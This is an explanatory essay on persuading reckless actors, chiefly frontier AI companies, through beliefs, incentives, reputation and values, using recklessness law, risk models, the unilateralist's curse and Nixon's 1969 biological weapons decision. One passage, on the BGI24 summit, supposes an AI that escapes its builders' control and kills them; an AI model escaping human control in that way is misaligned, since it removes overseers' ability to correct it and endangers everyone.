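# Persuading reckless actors: changing beliefs, incentives, reputation and values

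## What makes an actor reckless, and the three routes to changing its mind

Persuading a reckless actor means getting a person, company or state that knowingly endangers others to act differently, by changing what it believes, what it stands to gain or lose, or what it cares about. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* (2024) describes an early example from China's Warring States era, when a school called the Mohists tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. The Mohists also taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, so that war would be impractical for a ruler who ignored their arguments. Later efforts include arms control, economic sanctions, environmental treaties and corporate campaigns. The newest targets are the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some of whose leaders have warned that the technology could cause human extinction.

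### Recklessness, negligence and malice

Criminal law defines "reckless" more strictly than ordinary speech does, and its definition suits companies and governments as well as drivers. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US state law, reproduced by UMKC School of Law, defines four guilty states of mind. A person acts purposely if they want the harm, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the harm, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person fails to notice such a risk but should have noticed it. If even a careful person would not have known of the risk, the ignorance is innocent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan ranked the four guilty states in that order, from most to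 least blameworthy.

The word "consciously" separates recklessness from negligence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the conviction of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including some in which he imagined her death. Colorado had shown only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, when it needed to show that he knew they might be taken that way and sent them anyway. The opinion, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, describes recklessness as a "deliberate decision to endanger another". A warning may be enough for someone who has overlooked a danger, but a reckless person already knows about it, so an outsider has to find out why they decided to take the risk.

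A risk can be substantial even when the harm is unlikely. Kagan's example is a motorist speeding through a crowded area, whose chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. The worse the possible harm, the smaller the chance needed to make the risk substantial. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, but Häggström would not object if the risk were one in 10^30, and it is very hard to say where between those figures the line should fall. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström does not rest his case on that figure alone, because theorists still dispute calculations that multiply tiny chances by vast losses. The computer scientist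 Scott Aaronson has named 2% as the highest risk of AI wiping out humanity that he would accept, because AI might also rescue us from other dangers. Häggström worries that people will apply such a limit to each product separately. If every new model carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them is about 49% (0.98^35).

The remaining term, "unjustifiable", involves most of the moral judgement. A surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient is not reckless if she reasonably believes the patient has no safer chance. The Code's drafters used this example, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* repeats it. The drafters listed what to weigh (the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances known to the actor) but conceded that no formula for the final judgement avoids begging the question, so a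 jury has to decide. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains, the test of awareness is subjective but the test of justification is objective, so an actor cannot make a risk acceptable by sincerely believing that it is.

### Three cases

A laboratory head who honestly believes that the danger is negligible is not reckless. She may be right, or she may be negligent, depending on what a careful person would have seen. But if by "small" she means something like 1%, as people often do, she is fully aware of a substantial risk when a city is at stake. A head who deliberately avoids finding out falls between these two cases. The Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the contrary, so this rule helps only when the probability is high. Criminal lawyers also speak of opaque recklessness, when someone knows that an action is risky but never thinks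 through what could go wrong. The Code's wording does not clearly cover this.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a real case near this border. Most of its physicists thought a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but some uncertainty remained, and three of them studied the question more closely. Häggström emphasises that their 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", and that the Trinity test went ahead anyway. The test took place in July 1945, though, before the date of the report. Still, the people in charge knew of the question, and their defence has to be that they had good reason to think the chance was minute.

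The second laboratory head believes that the danger is large but expects a rival to go ahead anyway. She cannot plead ignorance, and Häggström argues that the leaders of the AI companies cannot either. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25%, and both signed a public statement on extinction that May. She must instead argue, like the surgeon, that she is justified because there is no safer option, since somebody else will go ahead if she stops. This defence depends on the added risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if she proceeds minus the chance if she abstains and the rival may proceed. If that difference is close to zero, the defence has some force. But her belief, like the surgeon's, has to be reasonable, and it is a belief about a competitor's intentions that she profits from holding and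 that the competitor could equally hold about her. Häggström likens the habit of reasoning this way to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it. Unless she has good evidence about the rival, her belief explains her conduct but does not excuse it, and she counts as reckless.

Some groups want the catastrophe. *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, a 2026 post on David Wood's blog dw2, discusses how society can constrain those who act recklessly "out of naivety or out of malice". In law, those who act out of malice are acting purposely rather than recklessly, and the practical difference is even larger. An earlier dw2 post describes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least 13 people, because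 it expected the attack to hasten the end times. Proof that a weapon could kill millions would have encouraged the cult, so groups like this call for policing more than persuasion.

### Heads, pockets and hearts

A crude sum shows what there is to work on. Suppose that an actor goes ahead whenever

B > p × (c + w × H)

where B is what it gains from the risky course, p is the added risk as the actor sees it, c is its own loss if the catastrophe happens, H is the harm to everybody else, and w is how much that harm matters to it. For Aum Shinrikyo w was negative: the harm was part of the attraction, and a higher p made the plan look better.

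*Heads* refers to measures that change beliefs, chiefly p. The calculation about the atmosphere was a check of this sort, and if it had come out the other way, it would have been an argument for stopping that needed no threat or moral appeal. Beliefs about rivals belong here too, since p depends on them. But decision-makers do not revise p by calculation alone. *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) begins its discussion of judgement biases with overconfidence, one of the reasons leaders depart from what a rational-actor model would predict.

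*Pockets* covers measures that change the material gains and losses, B and c. For example, cheaper solar power now gives even a power company that cares nothing about the climate a reason to burn less coal. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth of its starting price. The economic case for this route rests on the term w × H, because if w is zero, harm to others has no effect on the decision, however large it is. Similarly, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman write that the adoption of new technologies is inefficient when firms do not bear all the social damage. They add that a uniform rule for every sector helps but generally does not fix this.

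*Hearts* covers measures that change w or appeal to a concern the actor already has but has been neglecting. The best-known case is biological weapons. Sandberg observes that they lack the treaty enforcement that chemical weapons have, but that a strong taboo and general political agreement appear to be limiting their spread, "at least for now". It is hard to say how much of that restraint comes from conscience. A government might also avoid biological weapons because they work poorly as weapons, or because it fears what other governments would think.

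These labels are informal, and other writers divide the subject differently. The University of Minnesota Libraries' *Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, uses a model with a rider (reason), an elephant (emotion) and a path (circumstances). In its example, some people skipped the Covid vaccine in 2021 because they had no transport or no time, even though they neither doubted nor feared it. A leaflet about safety would not have helped them, just as a fine does little to correct a scientist who has misread the data.

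### Where reputation fits

It is tempting to add reputation as a fourth route. But a bad name does its damage through the three already described.

Some of the damage is financial. Boeing once had such a strong reputation for safety that people said "If it ain't Boeing, I ain't going". According to Wood, the company rushed out the 737 Max under pressure from Airbus, skipped retraining the pilots, and apparently overruled engineers' objections because a delay would hurt the share price. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and badly hurt the company's reputation. A reputation for safety helps sell aircraft, so in protecting the share price the managers damaged another of the company's financial assets.

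Reputation matters partly because contempt is painful. Most people dislike contempt even when it does them no other harm, and they want to see themselves as decent as well as have their neighbours see them that way. This motive belongs with hearts, though the sum above has no separate term for it. It is also hard to isolate, because contempt rarely comes without other harm.

The remaining part is information, because an actor has reason to think its project dangerous if people whose judgement it respects think so. Hennigan (2021) cites a 1982 experiment in which door-to-door collectors showed householders a list of neighbours who had already given. A long list made people more likely to donate. They may have concluded that the charity was sound, or they may have been ashamed to be missing from the list, and the experiment doesn't show which. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*,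 a forum post by an advocate of blunter warnings, claims that listeners take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious than when the speaker seems embarrassed. This claim rests on one campaigner's experience rather than an experiment, but it points to the same mechanism.

People running a campaign to shame a company need to know which of these they are counting on. Customers who do not care will keep buying, but the company's engineers may mind a great deal.

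### Why not simply forbid it?

Persuasion sounds feeble next to a law. One reason for trying it is that a state has no legislature above it. Another is the record of bans on technologies, which Sandberg reviews from margarine to nuclear weapons. He concludes that bans can work under three conditions:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious;
- nobody, or hardly anybody, wants it;
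- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. None of the bans Sandberg looks at was completely effective. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and difficult engineering, so governments could restrict access to both. Sandberg thinks human reproductive cloning stayed banned simply because so few people wanted it. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but failed because computer code is so portable. Decades of effort against recreational drugs have sharply reduced scientific research on them, but production and use are still widespread.

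These patterns come from a couple of dozen examples, and Sandberg does not test them on new ones. The condition about demand also comes close to meaning that bans work where they are hardly needed. But it does show where persuasion can help, because persuasion tries to lower demand. Several of the successes already rely on persuasion. Sandberg says that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions, and bans work better on research than on the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in the open and want funding and prestige from the rest of society, which smugglers and hobbyists do not.

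Both methods become less effective as the number of actors grows. Sandberg draws on the unilateralist's curse, the argument that where any one actor can cause the harm alone, a single misjudgement is enough, even if everyone means well. Suppose that twenty laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe. The chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Persuading ten of them to stay out reduces that only to about 40%, and makes no difference if one of the remaining ten is determined to proceed.

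AI does badly on the condition about demand. Sandberg calls it immensely desirable, and so puts more hope in making it safe than in restricting it. Häggström wants the companies to stop and thinks people should tell them to, but he does not expect that to be enough while their incentives favor continuing. He wants strict regulation, first in the United States and then through binding international agreements, which would require persuading governments.

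## Finding out who decides and why they accept the risk

People make a company's decisions, so anyone who wants to stop a dangerous project needs to know who could stop it and why they have not. Colleagues often accept the same risk for different reasons, so an argument that persuades one may not persuade another.

### Who can stop the project

The first step is to list everyone who could halt the project or withhold something it needs. In a company, these are usually the chief executive, the board, the larger investors, the suppliers and the few employees who couldn't be replaced quickly. In a state, they are ministers and the military. The next step is to note who could dismiss, outvote or overrule each person on the list.

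Sometimes very few people make the decision. As FJehn notes in *Who shapes global risk?* (2026), the US president can order a nuclear strike alone. He has four key advisers but does not need their consent, so persuading an adviser helps only if the president listens to that adviser.

It is harder to tell from outside who makes the decisions in a company, though a company that sells shares to the public has to publish its arrangements. The AI developer Anthropic did so before it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* adds that they cast it by majority vote, so four people can settle most of these questions. However, a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust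 elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the company's registration document.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes Anthropic's whole structure as insulation from investor pressure. Investors cannot force the founders to hurry or to slow down, so a shareholder campaign would achieve little there, however many shares the campaigners bought. At SpaceX, by contrast, the recent share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk, so a campaigner has one person to convince.

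A company's suppliers can influence its decisions even without votes. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply its computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and that it cannot cancel most of these agreements. Anthropic would therefore still owe money even if it stopped training models.

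Staff also have influence, although they rarely all agree. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories expressed different views in their personal comments. One Google employee thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

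The list should also include people who could prevent the actor from stopping. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) calls President Trump the loudest opponent of a slowdown. It also reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law. A chief executive who has been persuaded to slow down may therefore still need a court's permission.

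### Which reason carries the decision

Most decision-makers who accept a serious risk do so for one or more of five reasons. They think the danger is small, they gain from the project, they fear a rival, they believe they are the safest people to do the work, or they do not much care what happens to others. The reason that matters most for persuasion is the one without which they would decide differently.

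Decision-makers sometimes accept a risk for reasons other than money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, often treat companies as pure profit-seekers, but only as a worst case. They do not find this assumption plausible, since companies consist of people who care about what their products do, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

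Conduct is usually better evidence than explanation. The table gives some signs to look for. None of them is conclusive.

| Reason | Conduct that fits it | Conduct that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of the danger | Invites outsiders to test the product | Hides test results, or takes unusual precautions for itself |
| Private gain | Loses interest when the profit shrinks | Gives up revenue when nobody has asked it to |
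| Fear of a rival | Supports a rule that binds everybody | Carries on after the rival has dropped out |
| Belief in being the safest | Shares safety methods and compares its record with others' | Refuses the comparison |
| Indifference to others | Protects its customers but not bystanders | Pays to protect people who could never sue it |

Concealment is an especially useful sign that a company knows about a danger, since a company that thinks the danger negligible has much less to hide. FJehn says that the fossil fuel industry knew about global warming for decades while it financed misinformation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that Boeing hid the limitations of the 737 Max. But Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, are hard to interpret and that their failures are hard to predict, so an AI developer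 can also be honestly overconfident.

Sometimes one of the reasons for accepting a risk disappears, and we can see who continues without it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb, then told colleagues once war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that he later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. For Rotblat, fear of the rival was decisive. The project continued after Germany surrendered, so the people in charge must by then have had another reason, possibly a different rival.

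A company's support for a common rule is weaker evidence of its motives than it looks. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who feel unable to slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Executives who feared their rivals would behave this way, but so would executives who wanted to protect a lead. The AI company Perplexity told NPR, in a report carried by WKAR, that scepticism is warranted whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Perplexity competes with the leaders, so its own motives deserve the same scepticism. A better test would be whether a leading company supports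 a rule that would burden it more than the companies trailing it.

Stated reasons also change with the audience. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model's aims match its developers' intentions), as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blogger believes the schedule really did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original date, and its products kept appearing on schedule. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give up something for safety, though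 outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up.

People can also mislead themselves. David Wood suggests that those who see no alternative to a dangerous technology look for faults in the warnings to ease their conscience. If so, they may estimate the danger as low because they want to go ahead, and if that estimate is corrected they will look for another low one. In *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), Wood also argues that some people accept the risk from AI for a reason not usually listed: they expect ageing to kill them otherwise, and each day of delay means about 100,000 more deaths from ageing. At that rate, a year's delay means 36.5 million deaths, while a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so the risk is worth taking if it brings a cure forward by more than about two years and two months. This assumes that superintelligent AI would cure ageing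 at once and that nothing else would. Wood rejects the second assumption, and he works for a foundation that is raising money for research on ageing.

Even a group's most lurid statements may be a poor guide to what it wants. Mark Juergensmeyer, cited by FJehn, interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo after the Tokyo attack, some of them in jail. He concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. Commentators often take the cult's talk of the apocalypse as proof that it wanted to end the world, and prisoners have an obvious interest in denying that they wanted to kill everybody. But if Juergensmeyer is right, the cult was closer to indifferent about the harm than attracted by it, and it had a future of its own to lose.

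### The decision rule

A longer version of the earlier sum brings these reasons together. The actor proceeds if

B > (p − q × p′) × L + F + R

where

- B is its private benefit;
- p is its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it proceeds;
- q is the chance that a rival proceeds if it abstains;
- p′ is the chance of catastrophe if the rival does proceed;
- L is how bad the catastrophe would be by the actor's own lights, counting both its own loss and whatever weight it gives to other people's;
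- F is the penalty it expects, and R is what it expects to lose through a damaged reputation.

The expression in brackets is the added risk. It rests on the large assumption that if the actor goes ahead, the rival drops out or at least adds no danger of its own.

Suppose that B = 10, p and p′ are both 2%, q = 0.8, L = 500, and there is no penalty or loss of reputation. The added risk is 2% − (0.8 × 2%) = 0.4%, so the added expected loss is 0.4% of 500, or 2. The benefit of 10 is larger, so the actor proceeds, even though it considers the catastrophe fifty times as bad as the benefit is good.

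Without a rival, q would be zero and the cost would be 10, the same as the benefit, so the actor would gain nothing by proceeding. In this example, the actor proceeds only because of the rival. If the benefit were 30, it would proceed with or without a rival, and its talk of a rival would be an excuse. The rival also raises the level of risk the actor will accept, from anything below 2% to anything below 3.6%.

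These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure L. The rule also treats the actor as one person, but in a company the chief executive may collect most of B while the shareholders bear F. The rule is more useful for deciding which facts to look for than for predicting what anyone will do.

One such fact is how close the rivals are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one of them stopped for good, the others could probably reach the same point within about a year, so a high q is plausible unless something holds them back. Askell and colleagues say restraint is more likely when the companies trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates and lose a lot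 if nobody does, and when no company gains much by cheating or loses much if another cheats. They also question whether speed is worth as much as companies think, since late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers.

### Why knowing the danger may not be enough

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people may continue a project after learning that it could kill everyone, even if they care unusually much about humanity.

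In her main example, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. They believe that models become a threat to humanity at some size, but think there is only a 1% chance that this model is large enough. They value the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing it matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Cancelling the project would damage their career much more than that, so they deploy the model. If cancelling would destroy half the value of their career, they would have to value humanity's future at more than fifty careers for cancelling to make sense.

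The same thing happens with smaller choices. Suppose a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. They think systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking power away from humanity, and this bothers them, but using it would add only a tiny amount to the problem and save them $9,900.

Other people's choices further reduce the risk that a person seems to add by taking part. If everybody believes that enough others will use the dangerous systems anyway, even someone who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone has a reason to join in. In the decision rule, this is the case where q is close to 1 and the rival is equally dangerous, so the added risk is close to zero.

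Grace's argument is about incentives, and she offers little evidence of how people behave. It also relies on the catastrophe being uncertain or far away. Someone who expected it within five years would stand to lose their career along with everything else, so L would be far larger. But I would not assume that most people's concern for humanity is strong enough to outweigh a career at odds of 100 to 1. Grace notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

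### "Better us than them"

Now suppose the rival is more careless, with p′ at 4% and everything else unchanged. The added risk becomes 2% − 3.2% = −1.2%, and the cost becomes −6. The actor would proceed even if it gained nothing, because by its own estimates proceeding makes a catastrophe less likely.

Anthropic defends its existence this way. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds depend on how carefully people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues mention an extreme version of Anthropic's argument, in which a company could believe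 that its own system was worse than no system at all and still build it to prevent a rival from releasing something worse.

The argument that a more dangerous rival would take the actor's place is sound only when p, the risk if the actor proceeds, is smaller than q × p′, where q is the chance that the rival goes ahead if the actor abstains and p′ is the risk if it does. If q is 0.8, the rival has to be more than 1.25 times as dangerous as the actor to justify proceeding on safety grounds. If the rival is twice as dangerous, q has to be above 50%. A company that is only as careful as its rivals cannot use the argument, because proceeding never reduces the risk when p and p′ are equal.

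The assumption that the actor displaces its rival is a bigger problem. Anthropic did not replace OpenAI, and both are building frontier models. Suppose the rival has the same 80% chance of going ahead whatever the actor does, and the two risks are independent. If the actor joins, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 3.2% to about 5.1%, and the cost is 9.7 instead of −6. If the actor's entry instead makes the rival certain to go ahead, the cost is 13.6, which is more than the benefit.

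There is reason to think that entering a race speeds up the others. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's advances, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its rivals too. If so, a laboratory's advantage in safety has to outweigh the acceleration it causes across the industry, as a commenter notes on a forum post about *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic publication.

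Amodei answers that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions. This could make the argument work without any displacement, but the effect would have to be large. In the example, the rival would have to cut its own risk from 4% to about 1.5%, which is a lot to expect from imitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing leads others to race, and that a company can spread good practice from second place.

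Several companies can also make this argument at once, each believing it is the safest, though at most one can be right. For example, two companies might each put their own risk of causing a catastrophe at 2% and the other's at 4%, when the true figure is 4% for both. If each goes ahead in order to protect the world from the other, the chance of catastrophe is 7.8%, when it would have been zero if both had stayed out.

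Finally, an actor has choices besides proceeding and abstaining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland would rather pause as soon as possible, negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. They disagree partly about p. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, while he reads Amodei as believing a domestic slowdown could probably do it. The rest of the disagreement is about whether anyone can lower q, and a company that treats q as fixed has a convenient reason not to try.

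So the argument could be right for a particular company at a particular time. But a company that relies on it should be able to say what it thinks p, q and p′ are, how its own work affects the rival, and who outside the company has checked these claims.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Because of the unilateralist's curse, a project can go wrong even if nobody is greedy or afraid of a rival. Bostrom and colleagues quantify the problem with a model in which each person acts if her own estimate of the project's value to everybody is positive, and the estimates contain random errors.

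Their model has N people, a true value V, and errors with cumulative distribution F (a function here, not the penalty in the decision rule). The chance that at least one person wrongly goes ahead with a harmful project is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.

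A clear real case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Average opinion can therefore be the wrong thing for a persuader to measure. If nine laboratories put the risk of some step at 10% and a tenth laboratory puts it at 1%, the average is about 9%, but the tenth will probably take the step. An outsider with limited time should find out who is least worried, and why. Rivalry makes the problem worse, because the tenth laboratory's decision to go ahead raises q for all the others.

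The unilateralist's curse depends on people acting on their own estimates without considering why others have held back. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains what more thoughtful people would do. My decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, and if nobody else acts, they probably had doubts, so I should have doubts too. But if everybody reasons this way and stays silent, I learn nothing from their silence and have only my own judgement to go on. The solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. For fifteen people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, and who will act on anything better than even odds, the right rate is about 15%. In that model, the chance that somebody goes ahead with a harmful project falls from 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2%.

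Voting requires communication and some willingness to lose, but groups have managed something similar. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference to the group. They admit that history may count against it, since many advances came from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember successful defiance better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects.

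Who gets a vote also matters because some people decide early on that a dangerous project is a bad idea, and so never acquire the ability to carry it out. A vote among today's AI laboratories would leave out everyone who decided not to start one.

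## Changing what decision-makers believe about the danger

Argument can help only when a mistaken belief keeps the project going. A laboratory head who thinks the danger is small, or who expects a rival to go ahead, may change course if she learns that she is wrong, but argument will not sway one who has the facts right and prefers the money.

### Choosing the belief, the messenger and the setting

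A persuader can try to change four beliefs: how large the danger is, how exposed the actor is to it, how useful the project is, and what rivals intend. Campaigners usually start with the size of the danger, but under the decision rule, an actor that becomes more worried may still proceed. In the earlier example, the benefit was 10, the catastrophe counted as 500, the actor and its rival each had a 2% chance of causing it, and the rival was 80% likely to go ahead if the actor held back. Proceeding therefore added an expected harm of 2. Suppose a campaigner convinces the actor that the technology is twice as dangerous as it thought. Both chances rise to 4%, but proceeding adds only 0.8 percentage points of risk. The expected harm rises to 4, which is still less than the benefit of 10, so the actor proceeds. The higher estimate applies to the rival too, so holding back also looks more dangerous.

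If the actor instead learns that its own system carries a 4% risk while the rival's still carries 2%, the cost is 12 and the actor stops. The cost is also 12 if both systems carry a 4% risk but the actor comes to believe that the rival is only 40% likely to proceed. So test results on a particular product can do more to stop an actor than a general warning about the technology, and a general warning works better alongside evidence that rivals are less likely to proceed. An argument that the project is useless avoids these complications by lowering the benefit directly, but in this example the benefit would have to fall below 2 for the actor to stop.

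Decision-makers tend to listen to people from their own trade. Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers about the risks of their field in 2022, and later found that they preferred material written for a machine learning audience, usually by other machine learning researchers. Shermohammed and Gates suggest in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023) that a fellow researcher with a strong technical background may be the best person to talk to someone who doubts that human-level AI will ever arrive. A competitor is a poor messenger even when the warning is correct, because the competitor gains if the listener slows down.

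In private, a decision-maker can change course without admitting a mistake and can talk about secret work. But privacy also makes it easy to refuse or lie. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the Soviet germ weapons programme. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. He was also at his weakest politically, and his military officials habitually lied to him, so it isn't clear that he could have closed it. In 1992 the United States forced his successor, Boris Yeltsin, to admit publicly that the programme had existed. This ended the denials, but the officials who had run the programme kept their posts.

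### Appealing to self-interest

Some arguments appeal only to self-interest. In *Notes from BGI24*, Wood (2024) recalls a discussion about preventing an AI catastrophe among about a dozen participants at BGI24, a summit on AI in February 2024. One idea was to reason with "rogue actors", including hostile leaders, terrorists and billionaires. The argument was that an AI that escapes their control could kill them and everyone they love, and that there is no point in becoming fabulously wealthy if they die shortly afterwards.

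This argument concerns what the actor personally would lose in a catastrophe, so in principle it can persuade someone who doesn't care about anyone else's losses. It also works better for AI than for most dangers, because someone who builds an uncontrollable AI can't count on escaping the harm, whereas a factory owner can live upwind of the factory's smoke.

Wood doubts that persuading decision-makers of the danger would always work, because it depends on the listener being at least somewhat rational. Some of these people, he writes, accept that the world might be destroyed and somehow believe that they themselves are invincible.

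A perfectly rational listener might also refuse to stop. A selfish person weighs only his own life, not the eight billion others at stake. If he values his survival at 100 and the project at 10, he will accept up to a 10% chance of dying. He will accept even more if he thinks a rival would build the same system, since holding back would not save him. And someone who expects to die of old age unless AI produces a cure has a selfish reason to hurry. The appeal to self-interest therefore works best on people who already think disaster is likely. For someone who puts the risk at 2%, it needs to be combined with one of the other arguments.

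### How Nixon came to give up biological weapons

The United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons when President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. The decision followed a review that his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had ordered in May at the request of the defense secretary, Melvin Laird. Officials from the military, the State Department and the intelligence agencies took part, and the president's science advisers wrote a separate report.

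Outside scientists influenced the review privately and publicly. Kissinger consulted Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), the two men ran into each other at an airport. An August letter to Kissinger reported that specialists at a meeting wanted a comprehensive study and debate before the administration announced its position.

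The critics mainly argued that germ weapons were not very useful. A cloud of germs depends on the wind and the weather. Its victims take days to fall ill, which is too slow for most battles, and a contagious disease might spread to the attacker's own troops or allies. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It also had reason to stop because germ weapons could become a cheap way for poorer countries to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would, and American research was revealing how to do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but Laird sided with the critics.

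Some of these points were weaker than others. The official reasons for ending the programme included the claim that the weapons were unpredictable, but *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, observes that Nixon ended it just when it had finally reached fruition. This objection doesn't apply to the argument that the weapons added little to what the United States already had, whether or not they worked. Nixon seems to have taken this view. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

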